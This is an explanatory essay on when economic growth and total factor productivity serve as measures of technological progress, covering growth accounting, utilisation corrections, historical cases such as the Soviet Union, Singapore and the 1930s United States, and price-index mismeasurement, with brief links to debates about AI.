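# Economic growth as a proxy for technological progress: when and why the two diverge

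## Why growth is used as a stand-in for technological progress

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Technological progress is the discovery and adoption of better ways to produce things, and of better things to produce. Economists, historians and forecasters often infer technological progress from economic growth. They do so partly for convenience, because statistical offices publish growth figures every quarter, as a single number, in series that go back decades, and no office publishes a comparable number for technology. They also do so because, in the standard account, output per person can keep rising in the long run only if technology keeps improving. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which briefs the US Congress, describes productivity growth as generally the most important determinant of long-term growth.

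Arguments about artificial intelligence also rely on the link between growth and technological progress. Some people take weak productivity figures as a sign that AI has so far changed little. Others argue that a faster-growing economy will pay for more research and so reach advanced AI sooner. Both arguments depend on a few statistics and one formula, and it is hard to judge either without knowing how economists construct those statistics and that formula.

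### Real GDP, labour productivity and total factor productivity

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, defines gross domestic product (GDP) in its *Glossary* (2016) as the market value of the goods, services and structures a nation produces in a period, minus the value of what it uses up in producing them. The subtraction avoids counting a baker's flour twice, once as flour and once as part of the bread.

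GDP in current money rises when prices rise, even if nobody produces anything more. Statisticians therefore divide spending on each kind of product by a price index for that product, called the deflator. If spending on shoes rises by 5% and the price index for shoes by 3%, the real output of shoes has grown by about 2%. Real GDP is the total after this correction. Statisticians don't measure real output directly for most products, so any improvement missing from the price index is also missing from real GDP.

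Shoes, haircuts and computers have no common physical unit, and the total depends on how one weights them. Real GDP growth is, to a close approximation, the average of the growth rates of all the separate quantities, each weighted by its share of total spending:

gY = s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂ + … + sₙ·gₙ

Here gY is the growth rate of real GDP, g₁ is the growth rate of the quantity of product 1, s₁ is that product's spending share, and the shares add up to one. The economist Charles Jones, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2002), illustrates the rule with an economy that makes only computers and oranges. Consumers always spend half their income on each. If computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output stays constant, real GDP grows by 5% a year.

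American statisticians used to value every year's output at the prices of one fixed base year, which gave far too much weight to products whose prices had since collapsed. In Jones's example, this method shows growth rising from 5% towards 10% as computers, still valued at their old price, come to far outweigh oranges in total output. For 1998, it gives US growth of 6.6%, compared with just under 4% under the current method. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, dates the change of method to 1996. Statisticians now calculate each year's growth rate from the prices of two adjacent years, so the weights change with spending. A product therefore counts in real GDP growth in proportion to what people spend on it, however quickly it improves or gets cheaper.

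Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Output per person grows at the growth rate of labour productivity plus the growth rate of hours worked per person. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, which produces the official US figures, lists technological advance among the causes of higher labour productivity, along with better skills, better management, larger scale and more equipment per worker. For example, a worker who switches from a shovel to a digger moves more earth per hour, even if nothing has been invented since the first digger.

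Total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the usual statistical stand-in for technological progress, is the output growth left over after accounting for the growth of capital and labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates TFP for private business rather than the whole of GDP because national accountants estimate the output of government and non-profit institutions largely from what these bodies pay their staff. This method makes measured output move with input, so measured productivity growth is at or near zero. It also limits GDP as a proxy, because a new technology could transform a tax office with hardly any effect on real GDP.

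### The growth accounting formula

Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, set out the standard method in 1957 in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*. He began from a production function, Y = A·f(K, L), in which output Y depends on capital K, on labour L, and on a multiplier A that stands for the state of technology. Output can rise because K rises, because L rises, or because the same K and L yield more than before, which is a rise in A. In growth rates this becomes

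gY = gA + a·gK + (1 − a)·gL

where gY is the growth rate of real output, gK that of capital, gL that of labour, and gA that of TFP. The letter a is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third in the United States. Workers receive the rest, 1 − a.

The formula uses income shares because the elasticity it strictly needs, the percentage change in output that goes with a one per cent change in capital, cannot be observed directly. Solow assumed competitive markets, in which a firm pays for each input what the last unit of it adds to output. Capital's share of income then equals the elasticity. A further assumption, that doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, makes the two weights sum to one. Since A cannot be observed either, economists calculate gA by subtraction, as gY − a·gK − (1 − a)·gL, and many of them call it the Solow residual. If firms earn monopoly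 profits, or doubling both inputs more than doubles output, the resulting error is included in gA along with the technology.

The latest American figures illustrate the formula. For private business outside farming, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that from 1987 to 2025 output grew by an average of 2.9% a year, capital by 3.4% and labour by 1.4%. The labour figure combines 0.9% from more hours worked and 0.5% from a more educated and experienced workforce. The bureau puts the growth of the two inputs together at 2.1%, which implies a capital share of about 0.35. Capital therefore contributed about 1.2 percentage points of annual output growth and labour about 0.9. The bureau puts TFP growth at 0.9%, less than a third of output growth (the parts miss the total slightly because of rounding).

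### Why long-run growth per person comes back to technology

Two thirds of growth comes from sources other than technological progress, which makes growth look like a poor proxy. The argument for using it applies to the long run and depends on diminishing returns to capital.

Suppose a country doubles its machines per worker while technology stays the same. In the simplest version of the model, with a capital share of one third, output per worker rises by a factor of 2 to the power of one third, or about 26%. If households save a constant fraction of their income, saving also rises by 26%, but the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. As the country keeps adding machines, replacement eventually absorbs all of its saving, and capital and output per worker stop rising. A country that saves more will end up richer than one that saves less, but it will not grow faster indefinitely.

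Steady improvement in technology changes the outcome, because each year the existing stock of capital yields more, saving rises with income, and the stock can go on growing. In the long run of the standard model capital grows at the same rate as output. Write g for the growth of output per worker. Capital per worker then also grows at g, and the accounting formula becomes g = gA + a·g, which gives

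g = gA / (1 − a)

With TFP growth of 1% a year and a capital share of one third, output per worker grows by 1.5% a year. One percentage point comes directly from TFP, and the other half point comes from the additional capital that higher TFP makes worth installing.

Growth accounting attributes two thirds of the 1.5% to technology and the rest to the extra machines, while growth theory attributes all of it to technology, because without better technology nobody would have kept adding machines. Both answers are defensible. People often switch between them when they talk loosely about "productivity growth", and a reader who mistakes a labour productivity figure for a TFP figure will overstate the residual by half.

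Over 38 years, output per hour in American business grew at roughly the rate the model predicts. With TFP growth of 0.9% and a capital share of 0.35, the same calculation gives 1.4% a year. The changing make-up of the workforce adds 0.5 percentage points, for a total of about 1.9%, and measured growth was 2.0%. The match is a little lucky, because capital in fact grew about half a percentage point a year faster than output. There is no reason to expect a similar match over five years, or in a country that is building its first railways, because growth can then come from more capital or more hours worked without new technology.

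### Solow's finding and Abramovitz's warning

Solow applied his method to the United States between 1909 and 1949, when output per hour roughly doubled. He attributed about one eighth of the increase to the growth of capital per hour and the remaining seven eighths to technical change. Economists had tended to explain growth by saving and investment, and this result did much to make technology central to the study of growth.

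A year earlier, Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, had found something similar over a longer period and drawn a more cautious conclusion. Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, net national product per head, which is similar to GDP per head but deducts the wear on capital, roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per head fell slightly and capital per head tripled. With labour weighted three to one against capital, combined inputs per head rose by only 14%, which implies that their productivity rose by some 250%. Using weights from the 1870s raises the growth in inputs to 44% and lowers the growth in productivity to 175%, which does not overturn the result.

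Abramovitz described the apparent importance of productivity growth as "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth, rather than as technology, because economists knew little about why productivity rises. He also gave reasons to think measured productivity growth was too high. A larger economy allows a finer division of labour, so some of the measured growth may have come from the economy's size. The inputs were also undercounted. The workforce had fewer teenagers and old men than before, so an average hour of work was probably worth more. Spending on health, education, training and research raises future output just as a new machine does, but the statistics of his day did not treat it as investment. He still expected a "huge area" to remain after all such corrections.

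Statisticians have since made several of the corrections Solow asked for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now adjusts labour for age and education, and counts software and research and development as capital. Measured this way, TFP accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the 2.0% annual growth in output per hour since 1987. That is less than half, compared with the seven eighths Solow found. The two periods differ, so the whole gap can't be attributed to changes in measurement, but some of what Solow would have called technical change is now counted under inputs.

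TFP is both too broad and too narrow as a gauge of technology. It includes better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to better uses, all of which the bureau lists. It also leaves out part of the contribution to growth from research, which is clearly a source of technology, because that part is now counted in capital growth (gK). In 2024, software, research and similar products supplied 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in American business capital.

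The figures in Abramovitz's 1956 paper also showed that growth in output per head had slowed somewhat since the nineteenth century. He doubted that the data were good enough to establish this, but he attributed any slowdown to slower growth in hours and capital per head. Productivity had kept growing at a steady and perhaps rising pace. Someone who judged technology by output alone would have thought its progress was slowing when, on the best evidence of the time, it was not.

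### What "technological progress" can mean, and what people infer from growth

So far "technology" has meant the production methods of a whole economy. TFP is meant to measure this general frontier, but it reflects the methods that firms actually use, which may lag well behind the best available. People who argue about AI often use the word more narrowly, to mean the chips, algorithms, data centres and power that AI depends on. These can advance at quite a different rate from the general frontier. In Jones's economy of computers and oranges, the average growth rate is 5%, but neither industry grows at that rate.

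The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil draws a related distinction between individual technologies and technology as a whole. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he holds that any single technology improves rapidly for a while and then levels off, while the succession of technologies keeps overall progress exponential. Whether overall progress is exponential is disputed, and his critics accuse him of going well beyond the science. But the distinction does not depend on his law. We can infer little about overall progress from a plateau in one technology, or about any one technology from steady overall growth.

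"Technological progress" can also refer to the pace of research, or how much new knowledge researchers produce in a year, which is different from the frontier. If each advance takes more effort than the last, research effort has to keep growing for the frontier to move at a constant rate, and TFP figures alone will not show that increase in effort.

People often draw two inferences from growth together, although they are logically separate. The first treats growth as a measure of technological progress, so if output has grown slowly, technology must have advanced slowly. The second treats growth as a cause of progress, so if output will grow quickly, there will be more money, scientists and computers for research, and the next technology will come sooner. Either inference can hold when the other fails. If an economy grows only because more people go out to work, its growth shows no technological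 progress, but the larger income can still pay for more laboratories. A technology can also advance rapidly with money from a few investors while GDP barely moves.

Causation may also run the other way, from AI to growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this, starting from the observation that growth in output per head has long been relatively stable in industrialised countries and that AI may break the pattern. In some models AI raises the production of ordinary output, for instance by automating tasks, while in others it raises the production of knowledge, which speeds growth further. The paper concludes that the literature suggests sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. Some people therefore watch growth for early warning of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution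 did.

Inferring technological progress from growth requires four checks on the growth figure: removing the effects of added inputs and of booms and slumps, asking whether price statistics miss better and free products, working out how much weight fast-improving products have in the total, and allowing for the delay between an invention and its effect on measured productivity. Direct measures of research and of AI performance avoid the need to use output at all. They are also the starting point for inferring future research from growth, which depends on how much the size of the economy determines AI research budgets and on whether faster growth would speed up or delay AI. Whether growth can give early warning is a question about the first inference, applied to future years. Both inferences can be applied to US figures from 2023 to 2026.

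## Separating technology from added inputs and from booms and slumps

Take a country whose real output grows by 3% in a year, while its capital grows by 4% and the hours its people work grow by 1%. Owners of capital receive 35% of national income. Capital then contributes 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 percentage points of growth and labour 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 points. TFP growth is what remains:

3 − 1.4 − 0.65 = 0.95%

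Treating the 3% growth in output as the pace of technological progress would overstate it about threefold. Labour productivity growth, at 2%, is a better guide, but it is still about twice TFP growth. Capital per hour worked grew by 3%, which accounts for 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 percentage points of the 2%.

The estimate of 0.95% is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. With a capital share of 0.30, TFP growth is 1.1%, and with 0.40 it is 0.8%. If schooling and experience made the average hour of work 0.5% more productive, labour input grew by 1.5% rather than 1%, and TFP growth falls from 0.95% to about 0.6%. The estimate is precise enough to support the claim that technology contributed roughly a third of growth, but not to rank this country above another at 0.8%.

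### Fast growth with little progress at the frontier

The Soviet Union is the standard example of extensive growth, meaning growth from using more inputs rather than using them better. Between 1928 and 1985, additional capital and labour accounted for about three quarters of Soviet growth. Popov's *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* puts labour productivity growth in the 1930s at 3% a year and TFP growth at only 0.6%. In the 1950s the rates were higher, at 6% and 2.8%. TFP growth then fell decade by decade and was negative in the 1980s.

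Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, explain the slowdown differently. They find that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. But they can explain the decline in growth since 1950 with a constant rate of TFP growth, if each new machine added less to output than the one before. Japan and South Korea relied on capital about as heavily but did not suffer in the same way. Easterly and Fischer attribute the difference to Soviet capital being a poor substitute for labour.

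The two accounts differ partly because they use different formulas. Standard growth accounting weights capital by its share of income, which is usually fairly stable. If additional machines are rapidly becoming less useful, a stable weight overstates capital's contribution to output, and the shortfall in output appears as falling TFP. A formula that allows for poor substitution assigns the same shortfall to capital. The output and input data alone may therefore fit either stagnating technology or steady technology with a glut of machines. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, later found a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's statistical work and reported that correcting it substantially changes their results. Easterly and Fischer published a reply, and the explanation from poor substitution should count as unproven.

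Singapore grew much faster and for longer, and the dispute about its growth concerns the data more than the formula. In a 1992 paper, the economist Alwyn Young compared it with Hong Kong. According to Marginal Revolution's *What happened to Alywn Young's Hong Kong vs. Singapore contrast?* (2012), investment rose from 9% of Singapore's GDP in 1960 to 43% in 1984, while Hong Kong's stayed at about 20%. Both became rich, but Young found very little TFP growth in Singapore after subtracting the inputs. *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994) extended the exercise to South Korea and Taiwan, allowing for rising employment, better education and investment shares that had doubled, tripled or quadrupled. Output growth in the four economies was almost unprecedented, but their TFP growth was within the range that richer countries and Latin America had achieved over equally long periods.

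Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, checked this from the other side of the accounts. All income from output goes to either capital or labour, so Y = r·K + w·L, where r is the real return on a unit of capital and w is the real wage. Putting this into growth rates and rearranging gives

gY − a·gK − (1 − a)·gL = a·gr + (1 − a)·gw

The left side is TFP growth as Young calculated it, and the right side is the growth of returns and wages, weighted by the same shares. If workers earn more and owners of capital earn no less per machine, the economy must be getting more out of its inputs. The two sides are equal when the data are consistent. Hsieh found them similar for South Korea and Hong Kong, but the right side was more than 2 percentage points a year higher for Singapore.

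The gap arises because the national accounts show a build-up of capital large enough that the return on it should have fallen, but the returns Hsieh observed stayed constant. Either Singapore's statisticians overstated investment, or the returns Hsieh observed were not those earned on the capital being accumulated. There is some evidence for the second possibility, since the state gave favoured firms subsidies and lower taxes. Hsieh found that controls on financial markets don't explain the gap. Singapore's TFP growth is therefore uncertain by about 2 points a year, which is more than the average annual TFP growth of American business since 1987.

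Even perfectly measured TFP can grow without new inventions. China's economy grew by more than 9% a year on average for three decades after 1978. Investment was very high, but most estimates also find substantial TFP growth, much of which came from adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. When a Chinese steelworks replaced its open-hearth furnaces with basic oxygen furnaces, which an Austrian company had been running commercially since 1952, it got more steel from the same labour and capital. This raised Chinese TFP without adding to the world's knowledge of steelmaking. The movement of workers from farms to factories also raised TFP without requiring any new technology.

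TFP growth in a country that is catching up therefore measures both adoption and invention. The countries or industries closest to the frontier are a safer guide to progress there. These can include China in fields such as batteries, where its firms now develop new methods.

Guyana is a more extreme case. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil began pumping oil off its coast in December 2019, and in 2022 real GDP grew by more than 60%. Basic growth accounting counts machines, buildings and workers as inputs, but not oil in the ground. Even if Guyana's capital had grown by 30% that year and its labour by 3%, the formula would have produced TFP growth of close to 50%. The offshore technology, which foreign companies had developed for use in many places, did not improve by 50% that year. Economists can correct for this by treating the oil deposit as a third input with its own share of income,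 or by leaving out the oil sector and analysing the rest of the economy.

### Capital that technology draws in

In all these cases, the risk is giving technology too much credit for growth. Growth accounting can also give it too little, because it attributes to capital the output of machines that firms bought only because technology had improved.

One way to meet the objection is to count as capital's own contribution only the part of its growth that exceeds the growth of output, since capital keeps pace with output anyway in the long run of the standard model. Rearranging the growth accounting formula gives

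gY − gL = gA / (1 − a) + [a / (1 − a)]·(gK − gY)

In the worked example, the first term is 0.95 / 0.65 = 1.46 and the second is 0.54 × (4 − 3) = 0.54. The two add up to the 2% growth in output per hour. By this method, technology accounts for almost three quarters of that growth, compared with slightly less than half by the ordinary method.

This rearrangement changes little for Singapore if Young's figures are right. Dividing a TFP growth rate close to zero by 0.65 still gives a rate close to zero, and the rise in the investment share from 9% to 43% is a sign that capital grew much faster than output.

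The second term may still contain some technology. If chip makers halve the price of computing, firms buy far more of it, and real capital grows faster than output because of an invention. To address this, *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* (Fernald, 2014) splits American TFP growth into one part for equipment and consumer durables and another for everything else. If equipment gets cheaper relative to other output, Fernald infers that TFP is growing faster in making equipment. This inference is rough from quarter to quarter, because he and his co-authors found elsewhere that prices can take years to reflect changes in technology.

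### Correcting for how hard people and machines work

The formula so far counts a machine as the same amount of capital whether it runs for one shift or two, and an hour of work as the same amount of labor whether the worker is rushed or waiting for orders. In a slump, firms keep skilled workers they expect to need later and let machines stand idle. Output falls further than measured inputs, so TFP falls even though technology has not worsened. In a recovery, firms use their workers and machines more fully, and TFP rises.

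Statisticians don't observe effort, or in most industries the number of hours a machine runs. Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball found a way to infer both from a number that statisticians do collect, the hours that each employee works. Their method appears in a much-cited paper whose final version came out in 2006; the working paper is Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*

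They begin with a firm that wants to produce a given output at the lowest cost. Hiring workers and installing machines quickly is expensive, so in the short run the firm has to get more from those it already has. It can lengthen the working day, ask for more effort or run the machines for longer. Each of these also raises costs, since workers want compensation for long hours and hard work, and a premium for night shifts. To keep the total cost down, the firm uses all three rather than relying on one, so when it needs more labour, it raises hours and effort together.

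Machine time follows the same pattern for a slightly different reason. Adding a night shift means paying the premium, which is worthwhile when another hour from the existing staff has become expensive relative to the average hour. That happens when staff are already working long hours. Changes in hours per worker therefore move in proportion to changes in both effort and machine time, and for each industry Basu and colleagues can write

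output growth = γ·(growth of measured inputs) + β·(growth of hours per worker) + technology

The number γ allows for economies of scale. If it is above one, doubling inputs more than doubles output. The number β converts changes in hours per worker into estimates of unmeasured changes in effort and machine time. Measured inputs already include longer hours, so β covers only the extra effort and machine time that accompany them.

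The authors estimated this equation for 29 American industries, covering private business outside farming and mining from 1949 to 1996. Because firms also change their inputs when technology changes, which would bias a simple regression, they relied on input changes that followed oil price rises, shifts in defence spending and surprises in monetary policy. None of these should alter technology within a year. In durable goods manufacturing, a 1% rise in hours per worker went with 1.34% more output than measured inputs could explain. The figure was 2.13% for non-durable goods and 0.64% outside manufacturing, where the estimate was less certain.

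They used what remained in each industry as the measure of its technology. To get a national figure, they weighted each industry by its share of value added and gave extra weight to industries that buy a lot of materials, because a 1% gain in such an industry's total output is large compared with the value it adds.

In the worked example, suppose that longer hours per worker contributed 0.4 percentage points of the 1% growth in hours and new staff contributed the rest. With an economy-wide coefficient of 1.25, hidden utilisation rose by 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5%. Corrected TFP growth is therefore 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45%, so less than a sixth of the original 3% growth can be attributed to technology.

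### What happens just after technology improves

Basu and colleagues used a cleaner measure of technology to trace how the economy responds when technology improves by 1%. The table shows the change in each quantity's growth rate, in percentage points.

| | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.00 | +1.17 | +0.52 |
| Hours worked | −0.60 | +0.55 | +0.51 |
| Utilisation | −0.40 | +0.68 | +0.06 |
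| Uncorrected TFP | +0.44 | +0.76 | +0.09 |
| Business investment | −1.07 | +1.04 | +1.63 |

In the year technology improves, output doesn't change. Firms produce the same amount with fewer hours, less effort and less new equipment. Uncorrected TFP rises by less than half of the true improvement because utilisation falls. Most of the gain in output comes a year later, when firms start to use their workers and machines more intensively again, and hiring continues to raise output into the second year.

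The authors' preferred explanation is that prices adjust slowly. If prices and the money supply are fixed for the moment, customers buy about as much as before, so a firm that can make the same goods with less labour uses less labour. Once prices fall, sales and output rise. They support this with Italian data in which better technology reduced inputs only at firms that rarely changed their prices. They also list other explanations, including the time firms need to learn a new technology.

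Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson used a different statistical method and found that hours rise at once, rather than fall, when technology improves. Their result depends on whether the calculation uses the level of hours per person or its growth, and several other methods show hours falling, as Basu and his co-authors found. The effect may also have weakened. Hours fell by 0.62 points in the first year in the data up to 1979, but by 0.29 points in the data from 1980 to 1996, when output rose slightly in the year of the improvement.

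Over longer horizons, output rises by about 1.5 times the improvement in technology. The standard growth model predicts the same multiple when capital's share of income is one third, because better technology leads to more capital. But the estimates only weakly support this explanation. Total inputs end up slightly higher, though the increase may be due to chance, and business investment settles close to its old level.

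Technology accounts for an estimated 0% of the unpredictable movement in output within the same year, 19% after one year, 43% after three and 51% after ten. For uncorrected TFP, the shares at the same horizons are 18%, 56%, 70% and 76%. A single year of GDP growth therefore carries almost no information about that year's technology, and even TFP becomes a fair guide only after several years.

### Fernald's quarterly series

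The full correction needs detailed annual data on every industry, which arrive late. Fernald built a faster version that can appear about five weeks after each quarter ends. He starts by calculating ordinary TFP for American business, averaging two measures of output, one from spending and one from incomes, and combining 15 kinds of capital, from computers to land. He also adjusts for changes in who is working, because less skilled workers are more likely to lose their jobs in recessions. This makes the average hour of work more productive, so a calculation that ignores it overstates TFP growth in a slump.

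To make the correction, Fernald takes hours per worker in each industry and keeps only the swings lasting between two quarters and eight years, which removes slow trends such as a drift towards shorter weeks. He multiplies these swings by coefficients estimated from annual data, averages across industries and subtracts the result from TFP. The quarterly series doesn't correct for monopoly pricing or economies of scale, and it can't detect gains from labour and capital moving to industries that use them better. Fernald describes it as an improvement on the raw residual but does not claim it is a pure measure of technology.

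Fernald's uncorrected TFP, converted to annual figures, closely matches that of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with a correlation of 0.97. The corrected version is much less stable. In March 2014 he updated the coefficients using newer data. *Differences in Quarterly Utilization-Adjusted TFP by Vintage*, by Sims, found that the latest edition of the corrected series had a correlation of less than 0.6 with earlier ones. It was also less correlated with output and more negatively correlated with hours. A study of technology shocks could reach different conclusions depending on which edition it used. A striking reading for a single quarter, including any from the current AI boom, therefore deserves little weight until it has held up through a few revisions.

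### Rapid progress in a depressed economy: the United States in the 1930s

When output is depressed, an observer may make the opposite mistake and miss rapid progress. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field argued that the years 1929 to 1941 saw more technological progress than any comparable period in American history. His evidence included the new technologies and practices that businesses adopted.

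Field compared 1929, the last year before the Depression, with 1941, when output had recovered. According to a Hoover Institution review of his later book, employment and capital were about the same in both years, but real output was 33% to 40% higher in 1941, depending on the price index. If inputs did not change, the whole increase was TFP growth, at 2.4% to 2.8% a year. Output in the slump years of 1933 and 1938 did not show this growth.

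Comparing one peak with the next is a simple way to remove the effect of the business cycle, since firms use workers and machines about equally hard at both dates. It works less well if the peaks differ. Unemployment in 1941 was still above its 1929 level, so Field's method may understate progress. But factories with defence orders were also running extra shifts in 1941, which may lead the method to overstate it.

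Some of the TFP growth of the 1930s may also reflect added public inputs. In an interview quoted by Past Speaks' *Alexander J. Field on the 1930s* (2011), Field says that labour hours and private-sector capital hardly increased. But governments built roads, bridges and dams throughout the decade. Trucking companies that benefited from a new highway did not pay for it as a private input, so some of its contribution appears in their TFP, much as oil reserves do in Guyana's. The pattern across industries partly fits this explanation. In *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, Field (2006) calculates that manufacturing supplied 83% of TFP growth in private business outside farming from 1919 to 1929, but only 48% from 1929 to 1941. TFP growth within manufacturing halved, so the overall acceleration came from other industries, among which he stresses transport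 and distribution.

In *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) recalculated American TFP from 1899 to 1941 and rejected the claim that the 1930s had the fastest TFP growth of the century. Their 2019 version covers 38 industries, includes services that earlier estimates had neglected, and measures changes in labour quality more carefully. They estimate lower TFP growth for the whole period than earlier studies did, as one would expect when better workers count as additional input. They also find that TFP growth varied strongly over time and was spread across many industries.

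Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, still calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century, while the economist Robert Gordon gives that title to the 1940s. The re-estimate is a good reason to doubt Field's ranking but a much weaker reason to doubt that technology advanced quickly during the Depression, since progress could have been rapid without being the fastest of the century. The re-estimate also doesn't make output a reliable measure of technological progress, because American output was still depressed for most of the years in which firms were adopting the new methods.

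### How an uncorrected residual gives itself away

Readers often can't tell how a TFP figure was calculated. The easiest thing to check is whether it moves with the business cycle. In *Why Is Productivity Procyclical?*, Fernald and Basu (1999) consider four explanations for why measured productivity rises in booms and falls in recessions: technology may come in waves, firms may enjoy economies of scale when they produce more, utilisation may vary, or resources may move towards more productive industries. Only the first is technological. They note that economists long assumed the pattern was mostly mismeasurement, until some began to treat it as evidence that technology drives the cycle.

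A TFP series' correlation with inputs is better evidence of whether it reflects utilisation than its correlation with output, because better technology should also raise output sooner or later. Across the 29 industries studied by Basu and colleagues, the correction lowered the typical correlation between TFP and inputs from 0.15 to −0.33, and the typical correlation between TFP and output from 0.57 to 0.01. If TFP jumps in the same year that firms lengthen hours and hire, a large part of the jump is probably due to higher utilisation.

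Comparing industries also helps to tell technology from booms. Carmakers, banks and shops have little reason to make technical breakthroughs in the same quarter, but all of them get busier when customers spend more. For the economy as a whole, the correction cut the variance of measured technology growth by 45%, mainly by removing movements shared across industries. Within manufacturing, the corrected series was if anything more volatile than the raw one. A rise in TFP in almost every industry at once therefore suggests a boom, unless the industries have all recently adopted the same technology. A rise confined to mining or oil suggests an uncounted natural resource.

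Sharp falls in TFP are the clearest sign that it captures more than technology. A flood or a new regulation can reduce what a country produces from its inputs, but firms rarely forget how to produce things. If a measure of technology falls in a recession and recovers within two years, it is picking up idle workers and machines.

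## Checking whether price statistics miss better and free products

The corrections for inputs and utilisation take real output growth as given. If price indexes miss improvements in products, measured output growth is too low, and so is measured growth in labour productivity and TFP.

### How a missed improvement becomes inflation

Suppose people buy a million laptops in each of two years. The average price rises from $1,000 to $1,100, and the new laptops are 20% better than the old ones. Spending and a price index that ignores quality both rise by 10%, so the real output of laptops appears unchanged. With full quality adjustment, the price of a laptop of constant quality falls by about 8%, since 1.10 / 1.20 = 0.917, and real output rises by 20%. Ignoring quality therefore overstates inflation and, if laptops make up 2% of all spending, understates real GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points.

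When statisticians adjust prices for quality, the hard part is deciding how much better a new product is, such as whether a new laptop is 20% better than the old one. A matched-model index does not require that judgment, because it compares the price of the same product from one month to the next and leaves out a new product until its second month on sale. For a hedonic index, statisticians regress prices on characteristics such as speed and memory, then estimate how the price of a fixed set of characteristics has changed. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the US consumer price index for computers fell by about three quarters from 2005 to 2018. Buyers could have bought a machine of 2005 quality for a quarter of its old price, but few wanted one, so the amount they spent on a computer did not fall by three quarters.

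Missing a product's improvement distorts measured TFP less when firms buy the product as equipment. The statistics then understate growth in both output and capital, and the two errors partly cancel when economists subtract capital's contribution from output growth. For consumer products, the statistics understate only output growth, so there is no offsetting error.

### How large the error can be

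The economist William Nordhaus chose to study lighting because its quality is easy to measure. People buy candles, lamp oil and bulbs for light, which is measured in lumens. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), he estimated the cost of an hour of light of a given brightness with each successive technology, and compared it with a conventional price index of fuels and lamps. Between 1800 and 1992, the conventional index overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or 3.5% to 4% a year. This shows how large the error in a price index can be, but the figure can't be applied to GDP as a whole because few products have improved as much as lighting.

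A price index can also miss a new product's arrival. American companies began selling mobile telephone service in 1983, but the consumer price index left it out until the late 1990s. In *Cellular Telephone, New Products, and the CPI* (1999), Jerry Hausman treated a product that does not yet exist as one whose price is so high that nobody buys it. Its launch then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one. He estimated how demand responds to price, then extended the demand curve upwards to find the price at which purchases reach zero. A more cautious method assumes that the demand curve is a straight line, so the gain to consumers is half of their spending on the product divided by the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain equals their entire spending on the service. Hausman concluded that the official index for telecommunications was rising about 2.3 percentage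 points a year too fast.

The official method for measuring semiconductor prices worked for years and then stopped working. Intel used to cut the prices of older processors when it launched better ones, and a matched-model index, which follows the prices of individual chips, recorded the cuts. In the 2000s Intel largely stopped making these cuts, so the index barely moved even though each new chip still offered more performance for a similar price. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) measured quality by performance on benchmark tests and estimated that processor prices fell by roughly 40% a year around 2009 to 2013, while the official producer price index showed single-digit declines.

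Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, looked for the same problem across the whole economy. When a product disappears because a rival has replaced it, statisticians often assume that its price would have changed in line with the products that survived. If the replacement was a big improvement, the assumption hides it. Prices for a direct test are not available, but customers' behaviour provides an indirect one. If new products offer better value than the index implies, surviving products should lose market share to them. The missing growth is then

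missing growth = (annual percentage fall in the survivors' market share) / (σ − 1)

where σ measures how readily customers switch between products. With σ at 4, a fall of 1.5% a year in the survivors' share implies 0.5 percentage points of missing growth. Using American business establishments as a stand-in for products, Aghion and colleagues found missing growth of about half a point a year from 1983 to 2013. Most of it came from hotels and restaurants, and manufacturing contributed little. Set against official TFP growth of 0.9% a year since 1987, an error of this size would mean that the statistics miss more than a third of the true figure.

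All these methods need a price, and many digital services have none. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, proposed a measure to supplement GDP that adds the benefits people get from new and free goods. To value Facebook, they offered users money to give it up for a month and carried out some of the offers, so that people had a reason to answer honestly. Including Facebook would have raised the annual growth of their measure in the United States by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, which is a lot for one company but a small fraction of total growth.

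### Why the error does not explain the slowdown after 2004

American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones and social networks spread during the second period, so technology could have kept its pace while the statistics missed the gains. For this to explain the slowdown, the statistics would have to understate annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points more in the second period than in the first, because an error of constant size lowers both growth rates equally. Aghion and colleagues found that the amount of annual growth missed by the statistics hardly rose after 2005.

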